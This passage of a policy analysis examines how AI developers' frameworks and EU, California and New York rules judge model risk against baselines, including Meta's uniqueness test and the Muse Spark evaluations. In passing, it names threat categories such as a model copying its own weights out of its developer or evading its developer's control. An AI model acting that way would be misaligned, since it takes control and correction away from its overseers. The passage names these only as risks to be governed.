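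*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that this baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It is especially critical of developers that would justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one. "Exponential" is accurate if each release multiplies an attacker's chance of success by the same factor *u*. After *n* releases, a starting chance *p* has become

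p × uⁿ

The earlier example of compounding used a factor of 1.2. Even at 1.1, ten releases together multiply the chance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The table starts from a 3% chance and assumes that attackers can use every new model.

| Release | Chance of success | Ratio to previous model | Increase over previous model | Ratio to starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.3% | 1.1 | 0.3 points | 1.1 |
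| 5th | 4.8% | 1.1 | 0.4 points | 1.6 |
| 10th | 7.8% | 1.1 | 0.7 points | 2.6 |

Limiting the increase in percentage points would work somewhat better than limiting the ratio to the previous model, because that ratio is constant in this series. If the limit were half a point per release, the seventh model would be the first to exceed it. But the rule would only slow the drift, since ten releases each just under the limit could still add almost five points.

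Small steps are also hard to detect. Researchers would need about 53,000 people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 3.3% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need only about 350 per group to detect the full rise from 3% to 7.8%. Developers could therefore honestly report no significant uplift ten times in a row, even if the total rise was large enough to detect in a moderately large trial.

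A constant lag between closed and open models can also hide drift. Suppose a novice's chance of success with the best closed models, without safeguards, rises by half a percentage point each month, and open models match them *L* months later. The closed models' uplift over the open ones is then 0.5 × *L* points, whether the novice's total chance is 5% or 25%. If the lag shrinks from six months to three, the uplift falls from 3 points to 1.5. Each new closed model then looks half as risky, even though anyone can now download a more dangerous model than they could have with the longer lag.

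These examples leave out factors that would slow the growth. A closed model with effective safeguards may add almost nothing to what attackers can do, better defences could lower their chances, and no probability can exceed 100%. Still, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected, and notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems by predefined criteria within a stable baseline. Even Wallace and colleagues, whose results helped justify the release of gpt-oss, warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach the High or Critical level without any clear jump. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

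### What a developer cannot undo

Developers can reply that they have no way to undo other companies' releases. If a rival has published the weights of a dangerous model, people will have copies of it whatever anyone else does, and a company that withholds an equivalent model gives up the benefits without making the world much safer. This argument is convincing as an account of one company's decision at one moment.

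The reply is less convincing when the baseline includes the company's own earlier models, because the company chose to release them and can still restrict or withdraw the closed ones. The reply also covers only past releases, whereas a new open-weight release permanently raises the baseline for every later decision, including those of other developers. A full estimate of the new release's causal effect would include any later releases that it made easier to justify.

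The reply also doesn't settle who is responsible for the total risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%, so each can correctly put its own marginal contribution at 3.2 percentage points. These contributions add up to only 9.6 points, yet if all three developers stopped, the risk from them would fall from 99.2% to zero. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but they illustrate a complaint in *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, that the concept of marginal risk can justify unacceptable risk-taking.

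A rule based only on marginal risk will therefore pass any new model that adds little to the risk from existing models, however dangerous those become. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them. But neither Google nor Microsoft specifies a level of total risk above which it would stop counting existing models in a new model's favour.

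## Meta's test of whether a model uniquely enables harm

Meta's first framework gave existing alternatives even more weight than Google's and Microsoft's do. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, dated 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model only if a dangerous scenario "would not occur without this particular model" and Meta could not reduce the risk. So a single good substitute could keep a model below the top risk level. Meta mostly abandoned this test in April 2026.

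### The three levels in 2025

Meta began with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and worked back to threat scenarios that could produce them. It then rated models by how much they would help someone carry out a scenario.

| Level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development and limits access to a few experts |
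| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario, but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Withholds the model and works to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Releases the model |

In an appendix, Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and added that the outcome would not occur without the model. Meta set no numerical threshold for uplift because it considered the science of evaluation too immature. Experts would weigh the evidence, and senior managers would approve the result.

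Meta could later lower a critical rating. It would first pause development and look for barriers elsewhere on the path to a catastrophe, because each scenario covered only one essential part of that path. If it found one, it would add a scenario for that barrier and reassess the model, whose rating could then drop to high. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate safeguards.

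Meta gave several reasons for starting from outcomes. Abilities change as the technology develops, whereas the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, so a threshold based on ability alone could hold back a harmless model. Meta also wanted to concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which it saw as the most urgent dangers.

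There is a reasonable case for adding a uniqueness test to this approach, because stopping development is about the most drastic step a developer can take, and it prevents a catastrophe only if attackers have no other way of causing it. Meta's high risk level also covered models that were dangerous but did not uniquely enable harm.

### When two models can do the same thing

The test breaks down when more than one model is good enough. Let *S* be 1 if attackers can carry out a scenario with a given set of models, and 0 if they cannot. A model is uniquely enabling if removing it changes *S* from 1 to 0. Suppose two companies have released equally capable models, *a* and *b*, and either is enough for the attack:

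S(a and b) = 1, S(a) = 1, S(b) = 1, S(neither) = 0

If either *a* or *b* were removed, an attacker could still use the other, so neither model uniquely enables the attack. Yet the attack is possible only because the two companies released these models.

The result also depends on timing. If Meta had developed *a* first, the model would have been critical and Meta would have had to stop. Once a competitor released *b*, Meta could have resumed work on *a* without making it safer. The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the frontier, so Meta might not have to wait long.

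The high level might not have applied to the second model either. Meta defined uplift studies as experiments that compare people using the new model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the control group could use *b*, *a* would show little or no uplift, which points to a moderate rating and release. Meta did not require an uplift study for every model, so its experts could have reached a different conclusion.

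Meta seems to have overlooked this possibility. It reasoned that if a model did not uniquely enable an essential step, that step must still be a barrier, so nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. That follows if the model fails the test because it can't perform the step. But a model also fails if it can perform the step and something else can too, in which case the step is no longer a barrier.

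Lawyers know this as a weakness of the "but-for" test, under which a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the but-for test neither caused the damage. Some American courts have instead asked whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

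Legal theorists have proposed another solution, which is to count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of at least one set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Models *a* and *b* both pass this test because each is sufficient without the other.

### Criticisms of the 2025 wording

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the word "uniquely" unclear in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published three days after Meta's framework came out. The group asked whether a model would still count as uniquely enabling a scenario if another model could also enable it, or if a small group of human experts could also design the weapon.

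Meta's appendix partly answers both questions. The phrase "this particular model" implies that a model does not uniquely enable a harm if an equivalent model would also enable it. Human experts matter less in a scenario about low-skilled attackers, because an expert's ability to make a weapon does not help a novice who cannot recruit an expert. In a scenario about a well-resourced group of experts, the group's own skills could be enough to mean that the model does not uniquely enable the harm.

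The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have "all" of the abilities needed for a scenario, so a model that helped with a single important step would escape stricter safeguards. This criticism is fair for the critical level but less fair for the high level, which covered models that significantly improved performance on key tasks without enabling the whole scenario.

Read literally, the test also does not count very large increases in the probability of success. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 3% to 90%, the attack could still have occurred without the model. Meta could avoid this result by defining the scenario narrowly, for example as an attack that succeeds reliably, but then the rating would depend on how Meta defined the scenario.

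For a similar reason, some readers doubted that the high and critical risk levels were different. Meta included an outcome in its framework only if it was "net new", a criterion that OpenAI later adapted. Because cost is part of that criterion, a model that makes an attack cheaper always enables something new, namely the same attack on a smaller budget. Any uplift might therefore seem enough to make a model critical.

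The two levels can be separated only if the scenario is specified precisely. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without a model and $400,000 with it. If the scenario is an attack costing less than $500,000, the model enables it and could be critical. If the limit is $300,000, the model lowers the cost but not enough to enable the scenario, so it is high. Meta's cyber scenarios had no such figures. They referred to attacks that cost significantly less than black-market services or took little time.

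### What Meta changed in 2026

Version 2 of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. Meta now rates a model as high if deploying it "could substantially contribute to" any threat scenario, and defines contributing substantially as being "a material factor" in the outcome. California law uses a similar phrase, "materially contribute".

A model reaches the critical level if its continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, for example during training, or if its deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The second condition is the only part of the thresholds that still uses the uniqueness test. Meta still defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor, but it has deleted the sentence about what would not occur without the model.

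The new standard largely solves the problem of two equal models. If an attacker relies on *a*, then *a* is a material factor in the attack even if *b* would have worked just as well, so both models can be rated high. Uniqueness also matters less than before, because a model rated high already needs validated safeguards before deployment.

Meta closed a related gap in its definition of frontier AI. The appendix to the 2025 version covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones, although the introduction used the phrase "match or exceed". Under the appendix's wording, a model that only equalled a dangerous rival would have been outside the framework. Version 2 covers any model reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe. It also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

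Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called version 2 "significantly updated and more rigorous". Version 2 is more rigorous about which models need safeguards, and it adds loss of control to a framework that the Center for AI Policy had criticised for covering only misuse. But the stated consequences are milder, with "Stop" replaced by "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" by "Deploy with mitigations". The practical change may be smaller than the new wording suggests, since the 2025 version also let Meta continue once it had reduced the risk enough.

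"A material factor" is also vague, and the boundary between high and critical is uncertain. For chemical and biological risks, Meta counts theft of a model's weights as one way the model could contribute to a scenario before full deployment. Most models that would be dangerous to deploy without safeguards would also be dangerous if stolen, so whether Meta rates such a model high or critical may depend on how confident it is in its own security.

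### Other baselines in version 2

Although Meta made uniqueness less important, it uses several other comparisons in the same document.

| What Meta wants to know | What it compares with |
|---|---|
| Whether an outcome is "net new" and belongs in the framework | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| Whether AI makes a cyberattack or scam much cheaper or faster | An "ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
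| Whether a model helps people in an uplift study | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models |
| Whether a model needs harder cybersecurity tests | Human experts |
| Whether AI progress is accelerating substantially | Historical rates |
| How a model compares with similar ones | A reference class of models from Meta and other developers |

Meta's 2026 wording excludes general-purpose AI from the "net new" criterion, which is an important addition. The 2025 wording referred only to "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models. Once a public model let novices make a weapon, that outcome would no longer have been net new, and Meta could have dropped it from the framework just as the danger became real. Under the 2026 wording, the spread of dangerous AI models cannot cause an outcome to be dropped. New laboratory equipment or published methods still could, because the baseline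 is today's world without general-purpose AI, rather than the world of an earlier year.

The cyber baseline is less clear. Meta probably means a world without any company's frontier AI, but its appendix defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta itself is developing for deployment. Under that definition, the baseline could include every competitor's model. Even if Meta does mean any company's frontier AI, the baseline may include older and weaker AI models that the "net new" criterion excludes.

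The definition of uplift studies also doesn't fit the new thresholds well. In the earlier example, a new model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% with existing models to 12%. A study with existing models in the control group would find only that small increase, but the new model could be a material factor in an attack by a novice who used it. If Meta relied on such a study to decide whether to classify a model as high, it would reintroduce the problem that the new wording solves.

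Meta measures AI progress against a historical baseline, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their thresholds for AI research. Meta would consider progress to be accelerating substantially if a model reached the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication. This would have to happen in several areas, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, and for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each area within 18 months.

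Meta uses the reference class of comparable models to anticipate a new model's abilities and risks and to choose tests and safeguards. It did not make similarity to existing models a ground for a lower rating. Meta also promises to test those comparable models and publish the results in a "preparedness report" for each closed or open release of a frontier model, so that readers can see how capable the model is and how much it differs from others.

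### The comparisons Meta made for Muse Spark

Three weeks after adopting version 2, Meta published a report on Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high for chemical and biological risks before safeguards.

Much of the evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with the AI company Faculty. The tasks represented bottlenecks that would otherwise stop an attacker, such as making a chemical agent or keeping a plan secret. A response that earned at least 50% of the points counted as "possibly enabling", and one that earned at least 70% counted as "likely enabling". The tasks contained sensitive information, so Meta ran them on isolated computers, where it could not test competitors' closed models. It instead compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models. The table shows the number of tasks on which each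 model was at least possibly enabling.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and other operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Model C has smaller totals because Meta left out the tasks that model C refused. Muse Spark reached the threshold on 30 of the 44 tasks and model A on 29. Under the 2025 test, Muse Spark could hardly have been uniquely enabling if anyone could download a model that did almost as well. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, and wrote that it focused most on "absolute performance".

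The scores were nearly tied, but the comparison is imprecise because Meta used model A to grade all the responses, including model A's own, which might have inflated its score. None of the models had internet access or other tools, so the results probably underestimate what attackers could do with them. Existing models also had some influence on the choice of tasks, because Meta considered whether models released before 2026 could already complete them. These limitations don't change the main point that model A's score did not lower Muse Spark's rating.

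Meta mixed its baselines more in cybersecurity, where it rated Muse Spark moderate risk. Its direct evidence was that the model completed none of ten simulated attacks on networks of several computers. But for scams, it also argued that Muse Spark was roughly within the range of comparable models and showed no "step-change". Muse Spark scored 57.3 on the social engineering test, slightly above Kimi K2.5's 54.0 and further ahead of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. Such scores cannot show how much cheaper scams are than they would be in a world without frontier AI, which is the comparison Meta's framework calls for.

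In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) introduced another reference point, the company's previous model. Meta reported the new version's "incremental risk" and found no qualitatively new chemical or biological dangers. It still kept the high rating and extended the earlier safeguards to the new version.

The cybersecurity rating is stronger evidence that Meta was no longer giving a model credit for its rivals' abilities. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high before safeguards, so it treated the model as high. Other companies' models were well ahead on the harder tests:

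| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | A competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% (GPT-5.5) |
| CyberGym, reproducing flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| ExploitGym, writing working attacks in two hours | No result | 5 of 869 | 216 of 869 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

A developer using a post-AI baseline could have argued that such a model added little risk. Meta instead added refusals and monitoring for cyber misuse, and released the model after concluding that these reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

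Meta kept the weights of both Muse Spark models closed, so it could add safeguards around them. Meta also offers the more capable series it launched in October through its own services, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). An open-weight release would be a harder test of version 2, because Meta could not rely on such safeguards and would have more reason to argue that attackers could already download something equally dangerous.

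## The European Union's comparisons with the most advanced and similarly safe models

EU law compares AI models with one another to decide, for example, which companies must assess systemic risk and when they may do less testing. It does not set a baseline for estimating how much harm a model could cause. The binding obligations are in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet the obligations on systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Both documents use "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market.

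| What is at stake | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| Whether a provider must assess systemic risk | The most advanced general-purpose models |
| How good the assessment must be | The state of the art in research and practice |
| Whether the risk is acceptable | Tiers and criteria that the provider chooses |
| Whether the provider may do less testing and reporting | A "safe reference model" |
| Whether the Code's security measures apply | Open-weight models |

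### Which models count as advanced

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and security.

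This standard rises with every advance at the frontier. Suppose regulators scored all models on one index and covered any model within ten points of the highest scorer. A model with 70 points would be covered while the top score was 75. Once the top score reached 95, the same model would no longer be covered, even though it could help someone make a weapon just as well as before.

The Act also has a simpler test with a fixed threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can amend this figure to keep up with the state of the art. Until it does, the two tests give increasingly different results, because each year the definition excludes more old models and the fixed figure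 covers more new ones.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code complained about this in July 2025. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the Code for about 5 to 15 providers of models like OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise that threshold, find measures other than computing power or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

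One alternative is to measure capabilities directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines models' scores on a diverse set of benchmarks into an overall measure of capability. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few numbers. Regulators could then see which models are close to the most advanced ones, though someone would still have to decide how close is close enough. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

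The classification rules are the same in December 2026 as in 2024. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amended other parts of the Act from 27 July 2026, mainly by postponing obligations for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category. The online edition *Article 51*, which was checked against the official consolidated text, lists no changes to that article.

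New dangers are most likely to appear at the frontier first, and regulators have few staff, so there is a practical case for concentrating there. But the approach has a similar weakness to a post-AI baseline, since a dangerous ability may matter less to the law once it is common. The drafters asked the Commission to clarify that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. On a strict reading, help with a known pathogen might stop being a systemic risk once much weaker models could also provide it.

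The Code limits this problem for models that are still covered. Its signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They cannot drop biological weapons from the assessment on the grounds that older models are also dangerous. A provider whose model is no longer among the most advanced could still argue that none of these obligations apply to it.

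### The state of the art as a standard of practice

The Code calls for the provider's framework, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates to be "at least state-of-the-art". It usually calls for safeguards to be "appropriate", although Samwald and colleagues expect that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art too. A less advanced method is enough if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

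The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. The state of the art goes further, to "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". If every provider became careless, best practice might decline, but outside researchers could keep the state of the art high.

This standard is about the quality of the work and has little to do with baselines for harm. Two providers could run equally rigorous trials of the same model and find very different uplift if one gave its control group only a search engine and the other also allowed current chatbots. The Code lists human uplift studies as an example of an evaluation method but does not specify which tools the control group should have.

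Its description of CBRN risk also leaves the baseline unspecified. The risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", but the description doesn't specify whose barriers, in what year or with which tools. OpenAI's framework uses almost identical words and adds a 2021 baseline.

The Code does settle some of the other choices that make results hard to interpret. Providers must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the misusers they are worried about could. In a confidential Model Report, they must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. They must also describe how they ran each evaluation and, where applicable, how the model's scores compare with those of humans. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should therefore be able to find out what resources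 a control group had, even if the public cannot.

### Acceptance criteria that providers write themselves

Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the Code must determine that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The provider chooses the criteria, within limits. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and may also use risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers and why this keeps each risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable.

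It must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. A simplified version of the rule is that a provider may proceed only if

R + m ≤ L

where *R* is the estimated risk, *m* is the safety margin and *L* is the most risk the provider considers acceptable. The Code requires a justification for *L* but does not give it a value. In practice *R* may not be a number either, since the Code also accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical".

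The Code does not make entirely clear whether *R* should be absolute or marginal. It calls for the probability and severity of harm, and one of its example formats combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, which suggests absolute risk. But the Code refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model", and a provider could argue that this phrase excludes harm that existing models would have made possible anyway.

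OpenAI's framework, which it also uses to comply with Californian law, shows how much freedom providers have. Only the lower two of its three CBRN tiers have a baseline. In cybersecurity, the lowest tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources could include public AI models. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code lets providers use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for manipulation.

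As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it does not give a maximum probability for the incidents it is trying to prevent, so an outsider cannot tell how close a model came to the limit.

### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The Code's most detailed comparison between models determines how much scrutiny a new model needs. For each systemic risk, the provider assesses whether the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model, and can skip some work if it is.

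The provider starts by showing that the older model qualifies as a reference:

- The older model was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its provider found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The provider knows enough about the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models. It makes the same assumption about another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's weights.
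- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

It then compares the new model with the reference:

- After looking for risks in the new model, the provider does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase in ability if it does not materially increase the risk.
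- The provider knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

If the provider is short of information about either model, it must allow a wider safety margin.

A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluators before release, and its provider does not have to give outside researchers free access to it afterwards. The provider may also be able to skip six-monthly updates to the Model Report and the publication of a summary. It still has to submit a Model Report explaining why both models meet the conditions. These exemptions do not raise the amount of risk the provider may accept.

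The rule is mainly useful for model families. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that simultaneously trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, repeating every test on Sonnet would add little.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider released a large model in March 2026 after a full assessment, and now wants to release a smaller one. It developed both, so it has the weights and test records it needs. The benchmark results below are hypothetical.

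| Benchmark | Large model | Small model | Margin of error | Small model within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 62% | 60% | 1 point | Yes |
| Troubleshooting experiments | 48% | 48% | 1 point | Yes |
| Hacking challenges | 55% | 59% | 1 point | No |

If the small model also meets the other conditions, the provider can rely on the large model for biological risk. A better score in biology cannot offset a worse score in hacking, even if the small model is safer overall. For cybersecurity, the provider would have to show that a four-point increase is minor and makes no material difference to the risk. Otherwise, it needs external evaluators for that part of the assessment.

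How the provider releases the model also matters. If the large model is available only through the company's own services but the small one is open-weight, users could remove the small model's safeguards, and equal benchmark scores would not make up for that difference.

To use a competitor's closed model as the reference, the provider would need the model's weights and the other information required for a full assessment, which a competitor is unlikely to hand over. Public test scores and a subscription to the competitor's service are not enough. With an open-weight model, the provider can get the weights but might still lack details of its training and safeguards. The open model must also have been through the Code's process, unless it was on the market before 10 July 2025.

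Even with perfect information, a developer could not use a competitor's dangerous model as a reference, because a reference model's risks have to be acceptable. Microsoft and Google, by contrast, can take existing models into account whether or not those models are safe.

The exception for models released before July 2025 works like a fixed historical baseline. Such a model can qualify without having undergone the Code's full assessment, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This leniency has a limited effect because the models of that time were much less capable than today's. Providers can use them only to show that other fairly weak models are similarly safe.

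The Code is not explicit about whether small increases could accumulate. Suppose model B scores one point higher than model A and still counts as similarly safe, and the provider then uses B as the reference for model C. After ten such steps, the newest model could score ten points above A, even though no model since A has had a full assessment. The Code requires a reference model from after July 2025 to have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". If B's reduced assessment does not count as full, C has to be compared with A and the increases cannot build up. This seems the better reading, partly because the Code calls for signatories to interpret unclear provisions in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

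A reference model can also lose its status, for example after an incident reveals an unacceptable risk. The provider that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete all the work it had skipped. During that time, its model may still be on the market.

### The exemption from security measures

Commitment 6 of the Code requires providers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is presumably the same as Google's, that securing the less capable model has limited benefit.

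Without the exemption, a provider must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside groups, among other threats. At a minimum, the goal must cover an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million, several months and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. The provider must keep its security measures in place until it publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

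The Code's wording is stricter than Google's in that it exempts only models inferior to the open one, while Google's provision can cover a model that is only as capable as a public one with weaker security. It is more lenient in that it exempts those inferior models from the whole commitment. The Code also does not require another company to have released the open model, so a provider that published a strong open-weight model could stop applying the commitment's measures to its own weaker closed models.

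"Inferior" is hard to apply because the Code does not specify which abilities count. A closed model might be worse than an open one at mathematics but better at hacking. If the open model has to be better at everything relevant, the exemption will start later. Since open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in overall ability, the choice of abilities could change the start date by two or three months for a typical frontier model.

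The exemption makes most sense for theft by people who want to misuse the model. Commitment 6 also covers other dangers, such as sabotage of the training data and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A better open model does little to prevent either. The provider must still keep the model's other systemic risks acceptable, but the Code's specific measures against these dangers would no longer apply.

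### Whether competitors can affect safety as well as security

EU rules appear to let a provider judge security risks relative to open models. In an October 2025 brief, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, pointed out that it is less clear whether the provider may do the same for safety risks, such as misuse of a model by its users. Markus Anderljung, one of the brief's five authors, had been a vice-chair for the drafting of the Code, so the ambiguity is probably not just an outsider's misreading.

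It is debatable whether the Code lets providers consider competitors. Providers choose their own acceptance criteria, and nothing in the Code expressly rules this out. The Code even suggests market analyses of other models' capabilities as a source of information.

The structure of the Code supports the opposite reading. The Code includes an exemption for models weaker than open ones in its commitment on security but not in its commitment on safety. Where it does allow comparisons on safety, the reference model must have acceptable risks and the provider must know a great deal about it. It would be odd if a provider had to meet all those conditions to skip an external evaluation, but could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to an unsafe and poorly understood competitor. The provider must also keep the overall systemic risk acceptable, although the Code does not define "overall", which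 probably refers to all the risks from one model rather than from the whole industry.

On 17 July 2026, the AI Office met with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told the companies to use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This suggests that it would accept such clauses in some cases, but not as a routine way of setting safeguards.

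It is less certain what the clauses would allow. CADE's account describes providers advancing their models' capabilities in response to competitors that deploy potentially unsafe systems, while a second CADE account, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, describes providers changing their safety approach. Developing a stronger model with the same safeguards is different from weakening the safeguards. Neither account defines exceptional circumstances, and remarks at a meeting have less legal weight than an amendment to the Code or formal guidelines.

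### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

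These powers do not give the AI Office a common baseline to enforce. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show providers' choices, such as what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing, without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes a similar problem with biological risk, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

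Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter only. Meta, which is not listed, can show compliance in another way, but GovAI notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it judges such alternatives.

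A signatory that wanted to rely on a competitor's unsafe release would have to explain in its Model Report why its own model's risks were acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions they would stop being acceptable. The AI Office could then ask for the evidence or run its own tests of the model, using a baseline it chose.

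## Harm thresholds and exclusions in California and New York law

The EU lets providers choose their own risk limits, but California and New York define catastrophic risk by a fixed, absolute amount of harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both states also apply a pre-AI baseline to information. They exclude the risk from information that people can get without a foundation model (the legal term for a general-purpose AI model like those behind chatbots).

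### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in several parts.

| Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | A danger that a developer could anticipate and that is not negligible |
| "development, storage, use, or deployment" | Includes theft and internal use as well as public release |
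| "frontier model" | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning |
| "materially contribute" | The model may be one cause among several |
| "more than 50 people" | Deaths and serious injuries count together |
| "more than one billion dollars" | Damage to tangible or intangible property, but not lost share value |
| "a single incident" | Separate events do not add up |

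The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- Providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- Evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions narrow the definition considerably. It can cover a model that coaches someone through making a nerve agent, but apparently not one that coaches a hacker through an attack on a power grid, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Ten separate attacks that killed 20 people each would also fall outside the definition, despite the 200 deaths. The term "expert-level" implies a comparison with what a human expert could offer.

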